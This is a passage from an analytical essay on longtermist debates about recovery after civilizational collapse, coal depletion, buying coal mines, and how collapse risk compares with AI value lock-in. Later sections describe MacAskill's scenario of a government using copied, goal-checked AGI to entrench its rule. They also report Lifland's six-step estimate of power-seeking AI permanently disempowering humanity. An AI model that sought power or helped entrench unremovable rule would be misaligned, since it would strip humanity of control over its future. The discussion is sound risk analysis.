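Land is the larger limit. Dartnell says that a hectare of coppice, woodland that regrows from its stumps after each cutting, yields as much energy in a year as 5 to 10 tonnes of coal. At 25 GJ per tonne of coal, the 44 EJ of 1800–1850 averages about 35 million tonnes a year. Replacing that would take 3.5 to 7 million hectares, an area between the sizes of Belgium and the Republic of Ireland. Replacing the 166 EJ of coal burned in 2025 would take roughly 700 million to 1.3 billion hectares, around the area of the United States. Charcoal would need more land, because making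 it wastes much of the wood's energy. Wood could plausibly fuel the early stages of industry, but a return to today's level would also require other energy sources.

Vehicles can also run on wood. Heating wood with little air produces a gas that an ordinary engine can burn. Perhaps more than a million vehicles, including trucks, tractors and boats, ran on such gas during the Second World War, though some of the gas came from coal and coke (IEA Bioenergy, 2022). Williams and Denkenberger (2025) investigate whether people without an electricity grid could modify cars to generate power from wood gas and to chip the wood for it. This would help most in the first decades, while there were still working cars to modify.

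Dartnell remains doubtful for two reasons. A growing population needs more farmland and more timber, which often compete for the same land. Britain was already coppicing before it turned to coal, and still ran short. He thinks the best places to try would be parts of Scandinavia or Canada, with fast streams for electricity and large forests for heat. He also worries, in a passage quoted by the Long Now Foundation, that all these options require efficient turbines and engines. If survivors forgot how to build them, their descendants might never work it out again.

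### Could survivors manage with less coal?

Survivors would have some advantages over eighteenth-century Britain, and Rodriguez allows for gains as well as losses in her resources factor. If only 80 million people were left, farms and woods would hardly compete for land at first. Survivors who had kept the right books could build efficient engines or electric motors without first burning a lot of coal in inefficient engines. They could also melt scrap in small furnaces, which takes less energy than smelting the same metal from ore.

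Some countries have industrialized with little coal. MacAskill notes that Argentina and Brazil at first relied mainly on hydropower, oil and gas, and the Philippines mainly on oil. This shows that coal isn't essential, but it is much weaker evidence that industry could return without easy fossil fuels. Oil and gas are fossil fuels too, and most of what remains would be harder for survivors to reach than coal. These countries could also buy machines from others that had industrialized with coal.

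Brazil is a better example if the historian Warren Dean was right that São Paulo's industry ran mainly on firewood and charcoal in the first half of the twentieth century. Most scholars credit hydropower instead. Brannstrom tested Dean's claim and found it broadly right, but concluded that Dean had underestimated how much fossil fuel the factories burned. The case still suggests that a region with forests and rivers could industrialize with much less fossil fuel than Britain used, which makes Hoyle's categorical "no species" claim hard to defend.

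### Buying coal mines

If easily accessible coal would help survivors, one response is to leave more of it in the ground. MacAskill proposed at an effective altruism conference that donors buy a coal mine and close it. John Halstead, a researcher at the Forethought Foundation, spent about 50 hours on the idea and talked to more than ten experts. He concluded in *Should we buy coal mines?* (2022) that donors could probably do more good with other projects.

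The purchase price is only a small part of the cost. One American mine was for sale at $7.8 million, but a buyer would also have to restore the land, at about $30 million, and compensate the owner of the coal for lost payments. Halstead put the total at over $100 million. For a twenty-year lease on North Antelope Rochelle, the total was more than $6 billion, mostly in royalties the government would otherwise receive. Climate philanthropy worldwide totals $5–9 billion a year.

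The law also makes it hard to buy coal and leave it in the ground. Between 33 and 40 percent of American coal is on federal land, where leaseholders must mine it or lose the lease. Cold Button Issues gives the deadline as ten years in *The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes*. In Australia the states own the coal and choose who may mine it, and Halstead thought they were very unlikely to choose an environmentalist.

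A purchase also achieves nothing if the coal would have stayed in the ground anyway. Halstead saw this as a real risk in the United States, where coal seemed to be in long-term decline. American surface coal production fell from 590 million short tons in 2015 to 306 million in 2024, according to the National Mining Association's *U.S. Coal Production Trends 1980-2024* (2025). But Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that American coal use rose 10 percent in 2025, as power companies switched away from expensive gas.

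A commenter who seemed to know the mining industry replied that Halstead had based his price on the wrong mines, and that buyers could get a billion tonnes of currently unprofitable coal for $10–100 million, with little or no land to restore. Halstead answered that nobody might ever mine that coal, so buying it might change nothing. Such coal would also be a poor choice for survivors, since coal that modern companies can't dig at a profit is often hard to reach.

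Another commenter estimated the benefit in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The chance of collapse over the relevant period is 2 percent, and the chance that industry never returns after a collapse adds 50,000 microdooms, or 5 percent. The risk is therefore 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 microdooms.
2. Doubling the fossil fuel left in the ground would remove 5 percent of this risk, or 50 microdooms.
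3. About 5 percent of the fuel will stay there anyway, so leaving another 1 percent is a fifth of a doubling, worth 10 microdooms. If coal is half of the relevant fuel, another 1 percent of the coal is worth 5.
4. The world's coal reserves are worth about $25 trillion after extraction costs, so 1 percent costs $250 billion.
5. Other producers would make up part of the shortfall, so donors would have to buy twice as much, for $500 billion.
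6. The result is 5 / 500, or 0.01 microdooms per billion dollars.

On these figures, a billion dollars would reduce the chance of existential catastrophe by one in a hundred million. The commenter estimated that a billion dollars of government spending on clean-energy research would reduce it by one in five million, and a billion dollars of well-chosen research by one in 500,000, because ending fossil fuel use earlier leaves more of the fuel unburned.

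Most of the inputs are guesses, and the step 2 estimate could be far too low if fuel is the main obstacle to recovery. But raising it would increase the estimated value of clean-energy research by the same factor, since research helps survivors in the same way, so research would still look 20 to 200 times better than buying mines. Buying mines would look better only if mines were much cheaper than the commenter thought, or if research sped up the energy transition much less.

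Cold Button Issues suggests that the American government stockpile coal instead, because survivors might not manage to restart a highly mechanized mining industry. All the coal mined in the United States in 2020 contained roughly 10 EJ, nearly a quarter of the 44 EJ, and would have cost about $17 billion at the mine. That is several times the price of Halstead's North Antelope Rochelle lease per unit of energy, but survivors could use the coal without digging. They would need to live near the pile, though, and large piles of coal can catch fire. Government purchases would also raise the price of coal and encourage companies to mine more.

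### The people who would die

Clover's review of *What We Owe the Future* also objects on moral grounds to saving coal for survivors. Clover argues that MacAskill's reasoning disregards the deaths of billions in the collapse in favor of the benefits of future population growth. The microdoom calculation illustrates the complaint well, since a collapse that killed 99 percent of people but ended in recovery would count for nothing in it.

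The best reply is that planning for survivors doesn't imply indifference to the dead. The survivors and their children would be among the first to benefit from an easier recovery, and leaving coal unburned also spares people alive today some harm from climate change. MacAskill can count the deaths as a terrible loss and the failure to recover as a further one. In his note on Hiroshima, he warns readers not to overlook the destruction and suffering behind the city's quick recovery.

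Clover's objection is stronger when donors have to choose. Someone with $6 billion could buy the lease on the North Antelope Rochelle coal mine or spend the money on preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If prevention worked, it would save the people Clover thinks MacAskill neglects, and nobody would need the coal to rebuild.

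## Does likely recovery make collapse matter less than AI lock-in?

Longtermists can compare catastrophes by asking how probable each one is, how much value it would destroy and how long the damage would last. If survivors usually rebuild, the damage from a collapse usually ends. Advanced AI might instead let one set of rulers or values stay in control indefinitely, which researchers call AI lock-in. If both events were equally likely, lock-in would then be the greater loss. As a rough formula,

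Expected loss = probability × share of value lost × share of the future affected

If humanity has 700,000 years left, a lock-in that halved the value of all of them would destroy 50 percent of the future's value. That is about 350 times as much as would be lost in a collapse that wiped out everything of value for 1,000 years and then ended. But recovery isn't certain. A 5 percent chance that survivors never regain industry is an expected loss of about 5 percent of the future's value, which makes lock-in only about ten times as bad. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of permanent failure, not on whether a successful recovery takes 300 years or 3,000.

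### How AI could make values permanent

Chapter 4 of *What We Owe the Future* is about value lock-in. MacAskill argues in the book that powerful people often try to entrench their values. For example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

Most such rulers have eventually lost control. They died, their successors wanted different things, or rebels, foreign powers and new technologies upset their plans. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organization where he now works, MacAskill explains how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, might remove these obstacles. He draws on "AGI and Lock-in", a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman.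 Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI control over military and police robots, so that nobody can build disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original copy from time to time, to check that the working versions still have the same goal.

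MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution. A dictator could also stay in power personally. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The regime might not need to watch its citizens if it had designed them to support it.

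A government wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. It might first secure its power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and then use the twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

Lock-in can also be good. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it as a point after which there is much less uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. By that definition, a world that permanently protected liberal freedoms would also be locked in. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Both estimates cover good and bad lock-ins together, so neither can be used directly in the formula above.

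### Recovering into the same dangers

The main objection to ranking collapse so low is that a society that regains today's technology also regains the weapons and engineered diseases that may have destroyed the last one. The first collapse is evidence that such societies are fragile. In MacAskill's example with two models of the world, this evidence raises the estimated chance of another collapse from about 5 percent to about 33 percent.

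MacAskill stops at the second collapse, but the same reasoning can continue. The inputs here are only illustrative. Suppose that each recovery succeeds 95 percent of the time, that each rebuilt civilization has a 33 percent chance of collapsing, and that one which avoids collapse is safe for good. After a first collapse, humanity fails if it doesn't recover, or if it recovers, collapses again and fails later. If *F* is the chance of eventual failure, then

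*F* = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.33 × *F*

which gives *F* ≈ 7 percent. Now suppose that the first recovery uses up most of the remaining easy coal, so that a second recovery succeeds only 70 percent of the time and a third is impossible:

*F* = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.33 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.33) ≈ 22 percent

The last column below shows how many percentage points of collapse risk are as bad as one percentage point of lock-in risk, assuming that lock-in would destroy half the value of the future.

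| Case | Chance of eventual failure | Collapse points per lock-in point |
|---|---|---|
| A single 5% chance of failure | 5% | 10 |
| Repeated collapse, equal odds each time | 7% | 6.9 |
| Repeated collapse with depletion | 22% | 2.3 |
| Same, but a 10% chance of each further collapse | 8.5% | 5.9 |

Keeping the 33 percent fixed makes little difference. Updating it after a second collapse would raise the chance of a third to about 40 percent, but would only change the 22 percent to 23. The starting beliefs in MacAskill's example matter much more. As the last row shows, a lower chance of further collapses removes most of the effect of depletion.

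The assumed loss from lock-in matters just as much. If lock-in destroyed only a tenth of the future's value, a percentage point of collapse risk in the depletion case would be about twice as bad as a percentage point of lock-in risk.

### Getting through the time of perils

*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (2025) divides the problem differently. Its goal is "flourishing", which it defines as humanity's descendants living around other stars for most of the time that the universe is habitable:

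P(flourishing | catastrophe) = P(recovery | catastrophe) × P(flourishing | recovery)

Most research on collapse has estimated only the first factor. For the second, the post considers the "time of perils", the period between gaining the technology to destroy civilization and settling other stars. If the yearly risk of collapse is *r* and the period lasts *N* years, the chance of avoiding collapse throughout is roughly (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

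Depletion lengthens the time of perils, because each civilization takes the easiest resources first and the next one develops more slowly. The post calls this slowdown friction, and a friction of 4 means that progress takes four times as long. The table assumes that our own time of perils began in 1945 and lasts 120 years, which leaves us 40 years, while the next civilization would have to go through the whole period.

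| Yearly risk of collapse | Our chance now | Next civilization, friction 1.4 | Friction 4 | Friction 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 89% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 6% | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The post lists our chance of flourishing as 87 percent at a yearly risk of 0.3 percent, but its formula gives 89 percent. With the lowest risk and the highest friction, a collapse reduces that chance from 96 to 15 percent even if recovery is certain, which makes it about 84 percent as bad as extinction by this measure.

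Much of the loss comes from starting again rather than from depletion. With no friction and a yearly risk of 1.6 percent, the next civilization would have a 14 percent chance of getting through 120 years, nearly three-quarters lower than our 52 percent chance of getting through the remaining 40. But these figures leave out any later civilizations, which might succeed where the second failed, so they somewhat overstate the loss from one collapse.

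Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested informally that salvaged materials could make progress as easy for the next civilization as it was for ours. But according to the post, most refined metal might corrode into scattered particles within about 500 years, and repeated recycling also loses material. These losses are a good reason to doubt that salvage would help after several thousand years, but a weaker one if people rebuild within two centuries.

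The post deliberately leaves out how good life would be, so it counts a tyranny that spread across the galaxy as a success. It can therefore show that a collapse may be nearly as bad as extinction, but not how either compares with lock-in. It also says its argument is irrelevant if AGI arrives within about a decade and either kills everyone or solves all our other problems.

### A model of repeated collapse

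Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten imagined 1,000-year futures. In their model, a civilization uses up a stock of resources at a constant rate. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, then starts again after a delay with a fixed fraction of the original stock. The researchers ran each future 200 times with slightly different inputs, and seven of the ten collapsed in every run.

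In their "Living with the Land" future, for example, a society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it first collapses after 240 years. It then lies dormant for 100 years and recovers only 60 units, which last 24 years before it collapses again. Over the whole period, it is active 38 percent of the time. If it recovered 80 percent of its stock instead of 10 percent, it would be active about 70 percent of the time.

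The rate of depletion and the fraction recovered had the largest effects in six of the seven futures that always collapsed. In the seventh, random disasters mattered most. This fits the depletion case above but is only weak evidence for it, because the researchers chose most of the inputs to fit each future's story rather than measuring them. They also assumed that recovery always happens after the delay.

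The model also can't test Rodriguez's hope that surviving knowledge would speed up recovery. In the model, technology grows and shrinks without affecting resources, disasters or the length of the delay. Blanco and colleagues found that the share of technology surviving a collapse had a negligible effect on their results, but their equations guarantee this.

### Would a rebuilt world have worse values?

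Sienicki and Sienicki note that humanity could recover from a collapse and still be permanently disempowered, for example if the survivors' descendants rebuilt industry under rulers they could never remove.

History gives some reason to expect worse values after a long collapse. The notes to What We Owe The Future suggest that slavery became widespread only after people settled down to farm, and that many farming societies enslaved around 10 to 20 percent of their people. They also quote an estimate that well over three-quarters of people were in some form of bondage, including serfdom, at the end of the eighteenth century. Today the figure is about 0.5 percent, counting forced labor and forced marriage. If survivors and their descendants farmed for thousands of years, they might lose this progress, and nobody knows whether they would repeat it. But they might keep the idea that slavery is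 wrong, as they might keep the idea of the scientific method. If Kemp is right that today's states are deeply oppressive, a rebuilt world could even turn out fairer.

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) mention ways a catastrophe could make the outcome of AGI better or worse. The trauma could make global totalitarianism more likely, and AGI could then lock in the worse values that resulted. But losing industry would also delay AGI, perhaps for long enough that the bad values faded first. The delay could also help if people used it to prepare for AGI. However, survivors who had forgotten today's warnings might have to learn about AGI's dangers from the beginning.

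These effects could matter as much as the odds of recovery. Suppose humanity has a 7 percent chance of never recovering, and a bad lock-in would destroy half of the future's value. If a rebuilt world were ten percentage points more likely than ours to end in a bad lock-in, the total expected loss from a collapse would be about 12 percent of the future's value. If it were ten points less likely, the loss would be under 3 percent. We have no evidence about which case is closer to the truth.

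### How likely is lock-in?

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since made the argument in much more detail, but they argue mainly that lock-in would be possible. Its probability also depends on whether anyone gains enough power and wants to use it for lock-in.

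The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill conflates two ways values could become locked in. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid change, or competition in a stable universe might make the "fittest" values the most common without any ruler choosing them. The distinction matters for policy because spreading power among many countries would help prevent a takeover but might do nothing to stop competition from selecting bad values.

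The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks MacAskill greatly underrates the chance that AI itself will take over. MacAskill's figure for this century was about 3 percent, and Lifland's is 35 percent. Lifland follows a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in splitting a takeover into six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

| Step | Lifland's probability |
|---|---|
| AI capable of planning and gaining power is feasible by 2100 | 80% |
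| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 75% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 90% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 80% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 35 percent. Lowering each by ten percentage points would give about 16 percent, still five times MacAskill's figure. Lifland and MacAskill also disagree about how good or bad a civilization run by AI would be. MacAskill wrote that this is an open question, while Lifland is at least 95 percent confident that one run by misaligned AI would be bad.

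MacAskill has moved closer to Lifland's view on timing. Lifland took the book's figures to imply about a one-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2100, but in 2025 MacAskill cited a 77 percent chance of AGI by 2045 from the forecasting site Metaculus. If AGI comes that soon, there is little time for a collapse to happen first. With a 5 percent risk of collapse per century, spread evenly, the chance over twenty years is about 1 percent. If there is a 22 percent chance that humanity eventually fails to recover, the expected loss is 0.2 percent of the future's value. The expected loss from a 5 percent chance of a lock-in that destroyed half of that value would be 2.5 percent. The risk of collapse may not be spread evenly, though, since AI could help people make biological weapons before AGI arrives.

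MacAskill has another reason to rank lock-in higher. If humanity died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization on Earth. He also gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If these civilizations were as good as ours on average, preventing extinction might be worth 75 percent less than it seems. The same discount would apply to preventing an unrecovered collapse, since humanity would eventually die out in that case too. One point of lock-in risk would then matter as much as about nine points of collapse risk in the depletion case, instead of 2.3. This argument is speculative even for this debate, and it assumes we have no reason to prefer a future with humans in it.

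### Resilience work or AI safety?

Preventing collapse can conflict with preventing lock-in. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but would lock in more authoritarian rule and make the future 5 percent less valuable. If *P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* is the value of the future if we do, then the change in expected value is

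(*P*<sub>new</sub> − *P*<sub>old</sub>) × *K*<sub>old</sub> + *P*<sub>new</sub> × (*K*<sub>new</sub> − *K*<sub>old</sub>) = 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04

The government makes survival more likely but the future worse in expectation. The result is similar if it prevents a collapse instead. If there were a 10 percent chance of collapse, and a collapse had a 22 percent chance of leading to eventual failure, removing that risk would gain 2.2 percent, but the government would still lose 5 percent.

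Most choices are less stark, and donors also need to know how much each dollar achieves. Forethought's *Better Futures* distinguishes between the chance that we survive this century without a near-total loss of value and how good the future is if we do, and finds more room to improve the second. But a smaller problem may be the better one to fund if nobody has taken the cheap first steps.

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, by Denkenberger and his co-authors, compares AGI safety with preparing for a worldwide loss of electricity, such as by setting up backup radio networks and planning how to grow food without industry. They drew each uncertain input at random many times to get a range of results. One version of their model, which used a poll of effective altruism conference participants, gave 88 percent confidence that the 30-millionth dollar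 spent on preparation would do more for the long-term future than a dollar spent on AGI safety. The other version, which used one author's inputs, gave about 50 percent. For the next dollar spent on preparation at the time, both versions gave about 99 percent.

The comparison favors preparation largely because so few people had worked on it. It compares the first $30–50 million spent on preparation with further spending on AGI safety after the first $3 billion. AI safety should still get more money in total, according to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *New Paper on Artificial Intelligence, Solar Storms and Pandemics*. 80,000 Hours ranks resilience work below its top priorities because it knows of fewer good opportunities there, according to its *Civilisation resilience*.

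A second study, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), applied the same method to foods that people could produce with little sunlight after a nuclear war, such as mushrooms and seaweed. The two versions of the model gave 86 and 95 percent confidence that the 100-millionth dollar spent on these foods would be more cost-effective than spending on AGI safety. One version assumed that a full-scale nuclear war would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 1 to 90 percent, with a median of about 9 percent. The other assumed a reduction of 5 to 10 percent, with a median of about 7 percent. Both medians are close to the 7 percent chance of failure calculated above for repeated collapse without depletion.

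All four authors had ties to research on resilient foods, though two had also published on AGI safety. They found that the result would reverse only if they made three to five of the most important inputs pessimistic at once, but they warned that errors in the model itself could be very large. The biggest gap for the comparison with lock-in is that their AGI model covers only extinction, so it leaves out the value of safety work in preventing a permanent dictatorship in which people survive.
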